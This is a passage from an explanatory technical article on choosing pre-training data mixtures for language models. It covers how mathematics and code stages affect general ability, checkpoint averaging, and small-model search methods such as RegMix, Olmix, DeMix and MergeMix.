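| Code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
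| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 29.3 | 39.4 |

Training order had little effect on reasoning but greatly affected programming. The model that learned code first and then trained only on mathematics fell back to its starting score on HumanEval and kept only 4 of the 27 points it had gained on MBPP. The mixed model kept all of its programming ability but scored 4.3 points lower on GSM8K and 2.7 lower on MMLU. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model this small cannot absorb both kinds of data at once.

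General knowledge could be forgotten in the same way during a late stage with no general text. The experiment is more extreme than real schedules, though, because the share of code fell from 100% to zero. Shao and colleagues' training settings also include a warm-up to the full learning rate, which would have made the forgetting worse if the mathematics stage began with one. They trained their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model starting from a coding model, and kept 20% code and 10% general text in the mixture for all 500 billion tokens.

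Whether mathematics and code come before or during post-training also matters. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that saw no reasoning data in pre-training could catch up during fine-tuning. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One used only a general collection, which already contained some mathematics and code. For the other three, they replaced 20% of that collection with worked questions and answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The first of these three models used a varied set of 336 billion tokens, the second used 1.2 million carefully chosen long solutions, and the third used both.

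All three models trained with reasoning data beat the baseline on average before any fine-tuning. The model trained on the large, varied set did best, with relative gains of 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on reasoning data and applied reinforcement learning. The lead grew at each step and reached 19% on expert-level tests. The baseline did not catch up even with extra fine-tuning, and adding more fine-tuning data of mixed quality lowered mathematics scores by about 5%.

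These results support putting reasoning data into pre-training rather than leaving all of it to post-training. They do not show when in pre-training to add it, since every model trained on the data received it at a constant 20% throughout. Feng and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to timing, because they gave two models the same data in different orders and found that mathematics performance was better when most of the mathematics data came late. Akter and colleagues measured general ability with ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and RACE, so their experiment also did not test the closed-book recall of facts that a late stage is most likely to damage.

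Sorting the data within a stage can have similar side effects. ZGCM-1's developers trained two copies of their model on the same 10 billion tokens, one in random order and one with the general documents sorted from simple to complex vocabulary. The sorted run had a lower loss on code and mathematics tests, but its loss on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag was 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte higher. They used the sorted order for the first stage because they cared most about mathematics and code.

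### Repairing a fall in general scores

If general scores fall after the switch, the developer should first check whether they are still falling. Crystal's dip was deepest soon after the switch, and Gu and colleagues found that general loss also rose and then came down. Stopping the stage during such a dip would leave the model's general ability near its lowest point. Comparing several checkpoints with a control run avoids this.

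If the fall is real, there are four common remedies. The earlier example of a single weight, which predicts general text best at 0 and specialised text best at 1, shows how they are related. A first stage with 20% mathematics and code leaves the weight at 0.2. A second stage with 70% moves it to 0.7.

| Remedy | Final weight | General loss | Specialised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.245 | 0.045 |
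| Raise general text from 30% to 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shorten the stage so that the weight moves half as far | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.151 |
| Lower the learning rate so that the weight moves half as far | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.151 |
| Average the weights from before and after the stage | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.151 |

In this example, each of these remedies recovers general ability by giving up some of the gain in mathematics and code. In real training, they differ in how much of that gain they give up and in what else they change.

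Raising the share of general text is the only option that limits the damage however long the stage lasts, so it is the natural choice when scores keep falling. The added text should cover what the model is losing, such as encyclopedias and broad web pages if TriviaQA scores fall, or Chinese text if C-Eval scores fall. More tutorials and worked solutions would not help much with either.

Shortening the stage saves compute and makes sense when the model's mathematics and code scores have already levelled off. Crystal's last stage, for example, was not worth running at all. Shortening does not make sense while the model is still recovering from an abrupt switch.

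Lowering the learning rate also reduces random movement in the weights, so it can improve both general and specialised scores. This works best when the developer does it before the switch, as Xiaomi did, because a lower rate afterwards only slows the return. The published schedules do not isolate this effect, because every one that lowered the rate also changed the data, the length of the stage or both.

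**Averaging checkpoints** needs no further training. The developer takes the checkpoint from the switch and one from later in the stage and calculates, for each weight,

new weight = (1 − a) × earlier weight + a × later weight

The developer can test several values of a, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and keep the one with the best balance between general and specialised scores. The two checkpoints have to come from the same run, because models trained separately store similar abilities in different places, and averaging their weights usually produces a useless model.

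During pre-training, Yang and colleagues averaged checkpoints of IronLLM taken 10,000 steps (about 42 billion tokens) apart and started the next stage from the averaged model.

| Test | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Merged | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.3 | 53.2 | 54.2 | +1.0 |
| CMMLU | 48.4 | 48.9 | 49.9 | +1.0 |
| C-Eval | 48.1 | 47.7 | 49.5 | +1.4 |
| BBH | 35.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 | +1.2 |
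| GSM8K | 51.6 | 50.3 | 57.9 | +6.3 |
| MATH | 19.1 | 17.6 | 22.8 | +3.8 |
| MBPP | 36.2 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.0 |

The merged model matched or beat both checkpoints on every test. The GSM8K gain is too large to be chance. The MMLU gain is slightly too small to rule out chance on its own, but scores on the other three general tests also rose. Merging probably helped because the weights were still oscillating at a high learning rate and averaging two checkpoints brought them closer to the center of the loss valley. Lowering the learning rate has the same benefit, so merging may help much less once the rate has dropped.

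These checkpoints were close together and neither had lost general ability, so they show that merging removes noise, but not that it can restore knowledge lost in a long 70% stage. In Wolfe's account of continued pre-training, which is closer to that situation, merging an earlier checkpoint with a later one reversed much of a decline in general scores. A developer can test merging on a new model with very little compute by evaluating the merged weights on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions as well as on mathematics and code.

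## Searching for a mixture with small trial models

A developer can usually afford only one full training run, so it has to choose the mixture using cheaper experiments. Even with small models, testing every mixture would take too much compute. Seven domains with shares that move in steps of 10 percentage points give 8,008 possible mixtures, and training one model on 2 billion tokens for each would take about 16 trillion tokens, as many as some full runs. Search methods therefore train trial models on a sample of mixtures and predict how the rest would perform. The predictions are good for mathematics but poor for general ability, so these methods are least reliable for judging whether a specialised stage preserves general ability.

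### Predicting results from sampled mixtures

Many later methods follow or adapt RegMix. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, describe four steps:

1. Sample several hundred mixtures at random. The sampling includes extreme mixtures but follows the amount of data in each domain, so tiny domains rarely get large shares.
2. Train a small model on each mixture and measure the result that matters, such as loss on web text.
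3. Fit a program that predicts this result from the shares. They used LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
4. Predict the result for a very large number of new mixtures, which takes seconds, and average the 100 best into the final mixture.

Liu and colleagues trained 512 models, which they describe as having 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens each. Training all 512 took about 2% of the computing needed for one model of 1 billion parameters. The method assumes that the order of mixtures from best to worst stays the same for larger models and longer training, an assumption they call rank invariance.

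They tested this with rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same n mixtures:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

The rank correlation is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a trial swaps the best two of four mixtures, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. The ranking predicted from the small models had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking of 64 models of 1 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens.

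That figure applies only to loss on web text. The mixture chosen with RegMix averaged 47.3% on 14 general tests, against 45.1% for a human-chosen mixture and 46.8% for training on web pages alone. None of the 14 tests covered mathematics or programming, so the experiment did not test for a trade-off between those skills and general ability.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, sorted a large collection of text into 21 groups by meaning. They trained trial models on a first set of mixtures, fitted LightGBM to the results, sampled new mixtures from those with the best predicted scores and repeated the process. Each round improves the predictions for the most promising mixtures. The trial models had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, so this is a search for a late mixture, unlike RegMix's. However, the search aimed for the best scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Performance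 in mathematics and programming did not count, so the result cannot help a developer decide how much of either to add.

### How many trials, and how small

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed a similar method for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) used it to test settings that earlier researchers had often chosen without explanation. The paper compared trial models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 for trial models of 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for those of 15 million or more. It also found that RegMix's public code builds a model closer to 15 million parameters than to 1 million, which may be why 1-million-parameter models seemed to work.

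With m domains, Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) trials, or 24 for seven domains. The number comes from the formula they fit to each test:

predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the domains, and the trials determine c and the values of a. A domain with a more negative a lowers the loss more. The formula has m + 1 unknowns, so it needs at least m + 1 trials, and the error was close to zero with three times as many. Fitting a separate formula to each of the 52 tests gave a better final model than fitting one formula to their average.

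The chosen mixture is the one with the lowest average predicted loss, subject to two adjustments. A small penalty keeps it from moving too far from the natural proportions of the data, because the predictions contain errors and the mixture with the lowest predicted loss did not produce the best model. A cap also limits how many passes the run makes through each domain. If a developer has 0.2 trillion tokens of mathematics for a stage of 4 trillion and allows four passes, mathematics can fill at most 20% of the stage, even if a larger share has a lower predicted loss. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, Chen said that the share of web pages about software development rose from under 10% with a cap of two passes to about 35% with no cap.

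Olmix has two limitations for choosing a late-stage mixture. Its trial models train from scratch on a constant mixture, so they cannot measure forgetting. The correlation of about 0.9 is for the average over all 52 tests, including mathematics and code, so it does not measure how well the trials rank mixtures on general ability alone.

### Averaging weights instead of training

Training a separate model for every sampled mixture forces a choice between many poor trials and a few good ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, avoid this with a method called DeMix, which builds trial models by averaging the weights of a few trained ones. They work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media company, and used a model of 1.7 billion parameters:

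1. Train a base model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of general text.
2. Make a copy for each of seven datasets, one of general text, three of mathematics and three of code. Train each copy on up to 50 billion tokens, half from its dataset and half from general text.
3. For each candidate mixture, average the weights of the seven copies in the proportions of that mixture.
4. Run the averaged model on nine tests and average its ranks in general ability, code and mathematics.
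5. Fit LightGBM to the results, sample new mixtures near the best and repeat, for three rounds in all. Average the best predicted mixtures into the final one.

Testing one averaged model costs as much as training on 0.013 billion tokens, so the developer can try hundreds of mixtures.

Let Θ₀ be the weights of the base model and Δᵢ the change that training on dataset i makes to them. The copy for dataset i then has weights Θᵢ = Θ₀ + Δᵢ. For a mixture with proportions α₁ to α₇, which add up to 1, the averaged model is

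Θ = α₁Θ₁ + … + α₇Θ₇ = Θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + … + α₇Δ₇

DeMix assumes that training on the mixture itself would change the weights by about the same amount, α₁Δ₁ + … + α₇Δ₇.

The assumption holds when the changes are small. In the earlier example of a single weight w, suppose the loss on general text is still w² ÷ 2, but the loss on specialised text is three times as steep, at 3(1 − w)² ÷ 2. After one step from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01, the copy trained on general text stays at 0 and the copy trained on specialised text moves to 0.03. Their average is 0.015, the same value that a model trained on an even mixture reaches. If training continues until the weights settle, the copies end at 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but the model trained on the mixture ends at 0.75, so averaging understates the influence of the steeper domain.

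Li and colleagues measure the size of the change with

δ = Σ|Θᵢ − Θ₀| ÷ (Σ|Θᵢ| + Σ|Θ₀|)

where each sum runs over all the weights. It was about 10% after 30 billion tokens, which they consider small enough. To check, they combined one mathematics dataset and one code dataset in four ratios, both by averaging two copies and by training on the real mixture. The table gives the code scores, in per cent, after 50 billion tokens.

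| Code as a share of the two datasets | Averaged model | Model trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33.19 | 32.98 |
| 60% | 25.50 | 33.10 |
| 40% | 20.97 | 30.66 |
| 20% | 14.31 | 27.44 |

Models from real training kept most of their programming ability even when code was only a fifth of the two-part mixture, but averaged models lost more than half of it. A search that relies on averaged models may therefore choose more code than the model needs. The averaged models' code scores were 97% of those from real training after 2 billion tokens, when δ was 3%, but 75% after 50 billion.

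### How well trials rank mixtures for each ability

To find out which kinds of trial rank mixtures reliably, Li and colleagues trained 96 reference models on random mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. They then compared the ranking of those models with the rankings from several kinds of trial. The upper half of the table covers ordinary trials, which train one model per mixture, and the lower half covers DeMix. Each row is based on 112 trial models.

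| Trial models | Total cost (billion tokens) | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Trained on 4 billion | 448 | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 8 billion | 896 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 12 billion | 1,344 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Averaged from copies trained on 2 billion | 15 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Averaged from copies trained on 10 billion | 71 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
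| Averaged from copies trained on 30 billion | 211 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Averaged from copies trained on 50 billion | 351 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Even the trials that use the least compute rank mixtures well for mathematics. For general ability, ordinary trials are close to useless until each one trains on at least 8 billion tokens. Two unrelated rankings of 96 mixtures will usually have a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, so a correlation of 0.12 is no evidence of a link. DeMix does better, with a correlation of 0.64, and uses about a sixth as much compute as the best ordinary trials.

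Choosing between good mixtures is harder still. Among the best quarter of the reference models, the correlation for general ability was never above 0.40 for ordinary trials or 0.20 for DeMix. With only 24 models, correlations that low could easily arise by chance.

General scores hardly differ between these mixtures. At 1.7 billion parameters, a uniform mixture averaged 59.01% on the five general tests, which would place it 9th among the reference models. A mixture set by rule of thumb averaged 58.13% and would be 94th. The two are 85 places apart but differ by only 0.88 points, and the standard error of such an average is about half a point. Mathematics scores vary far more. The uniform mixture averaged 9.62% and one of DeMix's mixtures 19.26%.

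The small spread suggests that general scores don't depend much on the mixture within this range. But half of every trial model's data was general text, so no mixture in the search could have a specialised share above 50%, well short of 70%. The five tests also covered only commonsense and simple science, with nothing like TriviaQA, where DeepSeek's coding models lost most.

Extending the search to 70% would make the trials less accurate, because the copies could contain at most 30% general text. When Li and colleagues cut general text from 50% to 25%, the average correlation across the three abilities fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

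The poor correlations for general ability may also depend on how the developer divides the data. When Li and colleagues split it into 15 datasets instead of seven, ordinary trials, even those trained on only 2 billion tokens, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.66 for general ability. Among the best quarter of mixtures, though, the correlation was at most 0.31.

### The trade-off at 8 billion parameters

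Li and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter models on the mixtures each method chose at the smaller size. The table gives average scores in per cent. The specialised shares are calculated from the published weights, counting the general half of each copy's data as general text.

| Mixture | Specialised share | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB, 28 trials | 14% | 62.10 | 25.10 | 24.50 |
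| Uniform | 25% | 62.07 | 24.60 | 18.52 |
| RegMix, 56 trials | 25% | 62.02 | 25.77 | 23.52 |
| DeMix, 448 trials | 27% | 61.19 | 30.60 | 25.02 |
| CLIMB, 56 trials | 29% | 61.78 | 26.96 | 24.25 |
| DeMix, 112 trials | 36% | 60.81 | 27.80 | 28.94 |
| DeMix, 224 trials | 39% | 60.83 | 27.36 | 29.68 |
| DeMix, 56 trials | 49% | 60.32 | 27.61 | 34.14 |

General scores fall fairly steadily as the specialised share rises, by 1.75 points between the uniform mixture and the one with a 49% specialised share. The mixture from 224 DeMix trials, the best at the smaller size, scored 1.24 points lower than the uniform mixture on general ability, but 2.76 higher in code and 11.16 higher in mathematics. Many developers would accept that trade-off. However, the comparison does not show how well general ability was preserved, because the uniform mixture already contained mathematics and code and was not a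 control run on the earlier general text.

The choice of datasets matters as well as the total share. CLIMB's mixture had 14% specialised data, a much lower share than the uniform mixture, but beat it on mathematics by 6 points. About 70% of CLIMB's specialised tokens came from one good mathematics dataset, while half of the uniform mixture's came from a single code dataset.

The four DeMix searches differed only in the number of averaged models, yet their final specialised shares ranged from 27% to 49%, so the method does not determine the share precisely. This is partly because it scores mixtures by rank. General scores are so close together that the loss of 1.24 points lowers a mixture by 42 places, while the gain of 11.16 points in mathematics raises it by 47. One point of general ability therefore counts for about as much as eight points of mathematics, and small random changes in general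 scores can move a mixture many places.

Li and colleagues also published a complete three-stage plan. Mathematics and code make up 11% of the first 14.4 trillion tokens, 30% of the next 6 trillion and 39% of the last 2 trillion, or 19% overall. They chose the first stage's mixture based on data quality and general tests, and used DeMix only for the other two stages.

### Averaging for mid-training

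Averaging should work better in mid-training, when the model has already learned a lot and a short trial moves the weights less. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take a model trained on 2 trillion tokens and train four copies of it on up to 5 billion tokens each, one on mathematics, one on code, one on instruction data and one on web pages and other text. They then average the copies in 40 combinations and fit a separate predictor for each ability.

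They also work out how large the error should be. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss on domain k at the starting weights, Hₖ the curvature of that loss, λₖ the domain's share, η the learning rate and T the number of steps. Training on the mixture gives approximately

Θ₀ − ηT Σₖ λₖgₖ + ½(ηT)² Σₖ Σⱼ λₖλⱼHₖgⱼ

and averaging the copies gives approximately

Θ₀ − ηT Σₖ λₖgₖ + ½(ηT)² Σₖ λₖHₖgₖ

The first two terms are the same, but the last ones differ because in mixed training each domain's updates change the gradients of the others, while the copies train separately. The gap grows with the square of ηT, so doubling the length of the trial roughly quadruples it. This is why the runs are short. Wang and colleagues also keep the learning rate constant.

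Checks on real mid-training with 12 mixtures were encouraging. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.92 overall, 0.98 for professional knowledge such as MMLU, 0.84 for mathematics and 0.80 for code. It was lowest, at 0.72, for the language group, which contains TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions, reading tests and WinoGrande. With 12 mixtures these correlations are imprecise, so the differences between groups could be chance.

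They then trained on 200 billion tokens of the mixture predicted to perform best and compared it with a mixture that Ant Group's data team had tuned by hand for an earlier model.

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the data available | 57.1 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| Tuned by hand | 59.3 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 78.9 | 57.1 |
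| MergeMix | 60.4 | 51.6 | 55.6 | 78.9 | 57.3 |

The mixture MergeMix found matched the hand-tuned one on language and did slightly better elsewhere. The search used 20 billion training tokens instead of 2 trillion, and the mixture also worked well for a model with twice as many parameters. Like DeMix, MergeMix compares candidate mixtures with each other and has no control run on the earlier data. A trial of 5 billion tokens cannot show how much a model will forget over several trillion.

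### How the target decides the winner

Every search needs a single number to improve, and that number determines how much general ability the developer is willing to lose. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model with about 1 trillion parameters, states its target openly:

target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

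Each term is an average loss on private tests, relative to a fixed reference model's loss, so lower is better. The general category includes trivia questions, which test recall of facts.

Two invented mixtures illustrate the effect of the weights. In this example, each loss is divided by the reference model's loss, so 1.00 means the two losses are equal.

| | Coding | STEM | Mathematics | General | Multilingual | Microsoft's target | Equal weights |
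|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-heavy mixture | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.979 | 0.976 |

Microsoft gives coding a weight of 0.5 and general knowledge a weight of 0.1, so a 1% improvement in coding makes up for a 5% decline in general knowledge. The code-heavy mixture therefore scores best, although its general loss is 9% higher than the balanced mixture's. With equal weights, the balanced mixture would score best. Microsoft's weights suit a company that mainly wants a strong coding and reasoning model, but a mixture that scores best under them may still have lost general ability.

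For the 30 trillion tokens of the main stage, Microsoft chose a mixture of 54.6% code, 5.4% mathematics, and 15.8% other STEM text, with the rest drawn from other sources. In mid-training, the mixture was 55% code, 35% STEM and mathematics combined, and 10% everything else.

A developer who wants to preserve general language ability can set a limit on how far it may fall instead of giving it a weight. MergeMix works with any rule for combining the predicted scores, so the rule can reject every mixture whose predicted general score is more than a point below the old mixture's, then choose the best of the rest for mathematics and code. Gu and colleagues' critical mixture ratio uses the same idea, with a tolerance on loss. The limit should be stricter than the drop the developer would accept, because predictions of general ability are so uncertain.

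### When the ranking changes with scale

Microsoft AI trained several thousand trial models and found a case where rank invariance failed. For an earlier model, the team compared a mixture with about 50% code to one with much more STEM text. In small trials, the STEM-heavy mixture had lower loss on STEM tests. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The STEM-heavy model led early on, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through, even on the STEM tests.

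The team suspects two sources of good STEM text that contained many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Such text helps a small model in a short run, but a large model in a long run soon has little left to learn from it. The same could happen with a small, excellent mathematics dataset in a long late stage of training.

A short trial doesn't show the effects of repeated data unless the developer reproduces the repetition. Microsoft's main stage went through the mathematics 5.3 times. A trial of 100 billion tokens with the same 5.4% share would use 5.4 billion tokens of mathematics, which a large dataset could supply without repeats. Limiting the trial to about 1 billion distinct tokens of mathematics makes it repeat them as often as the full run. Microsoft shrinks its datasets this way for some trials and tests each change at several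 model sizes. It also retrained its final candidates with about 2.8 times as much computing before choosing one.

### Setting up trials for a late stage

To find a late-stage mixture, the trial models should start from the checkpoint where the mixture changes, or from a smaller model trained on the same first-stage mixture.

The developer can then use short trials to choose between mathematics datasets, since even trials of 2 billion tokens ranked mixtures well on mathematics. Choosing the total share of mathematics and code requires fewer but longer trials, each compared with a control run on both general loss and factual recall.

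In Olmix, Chen and colleagues reduce the number of long trials by freezing the proportions within a group of domains and treating the group as one domain. For example, if three general domains have proportions of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the search gives the group 40% of the new mixture, their shares become 10%, 10% and 20%. Freezing the proportions within general text, within mathematics and within code leaves only three domains, so the rule of 3(m + 1) gives 12 trials.

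In a simulated project with five changes to the data, this technique needed 216 trials instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement. It works less well when a frozen domain and a new one teach the same skill. For example, after adding a large code dataset, Chen and colleagues had to recalculate the share of web pages about software development. For the same reason, a developer who uses far more code in a late stage should let the search set the share of programming pages separately instead of freezing it with the rest of the general text.
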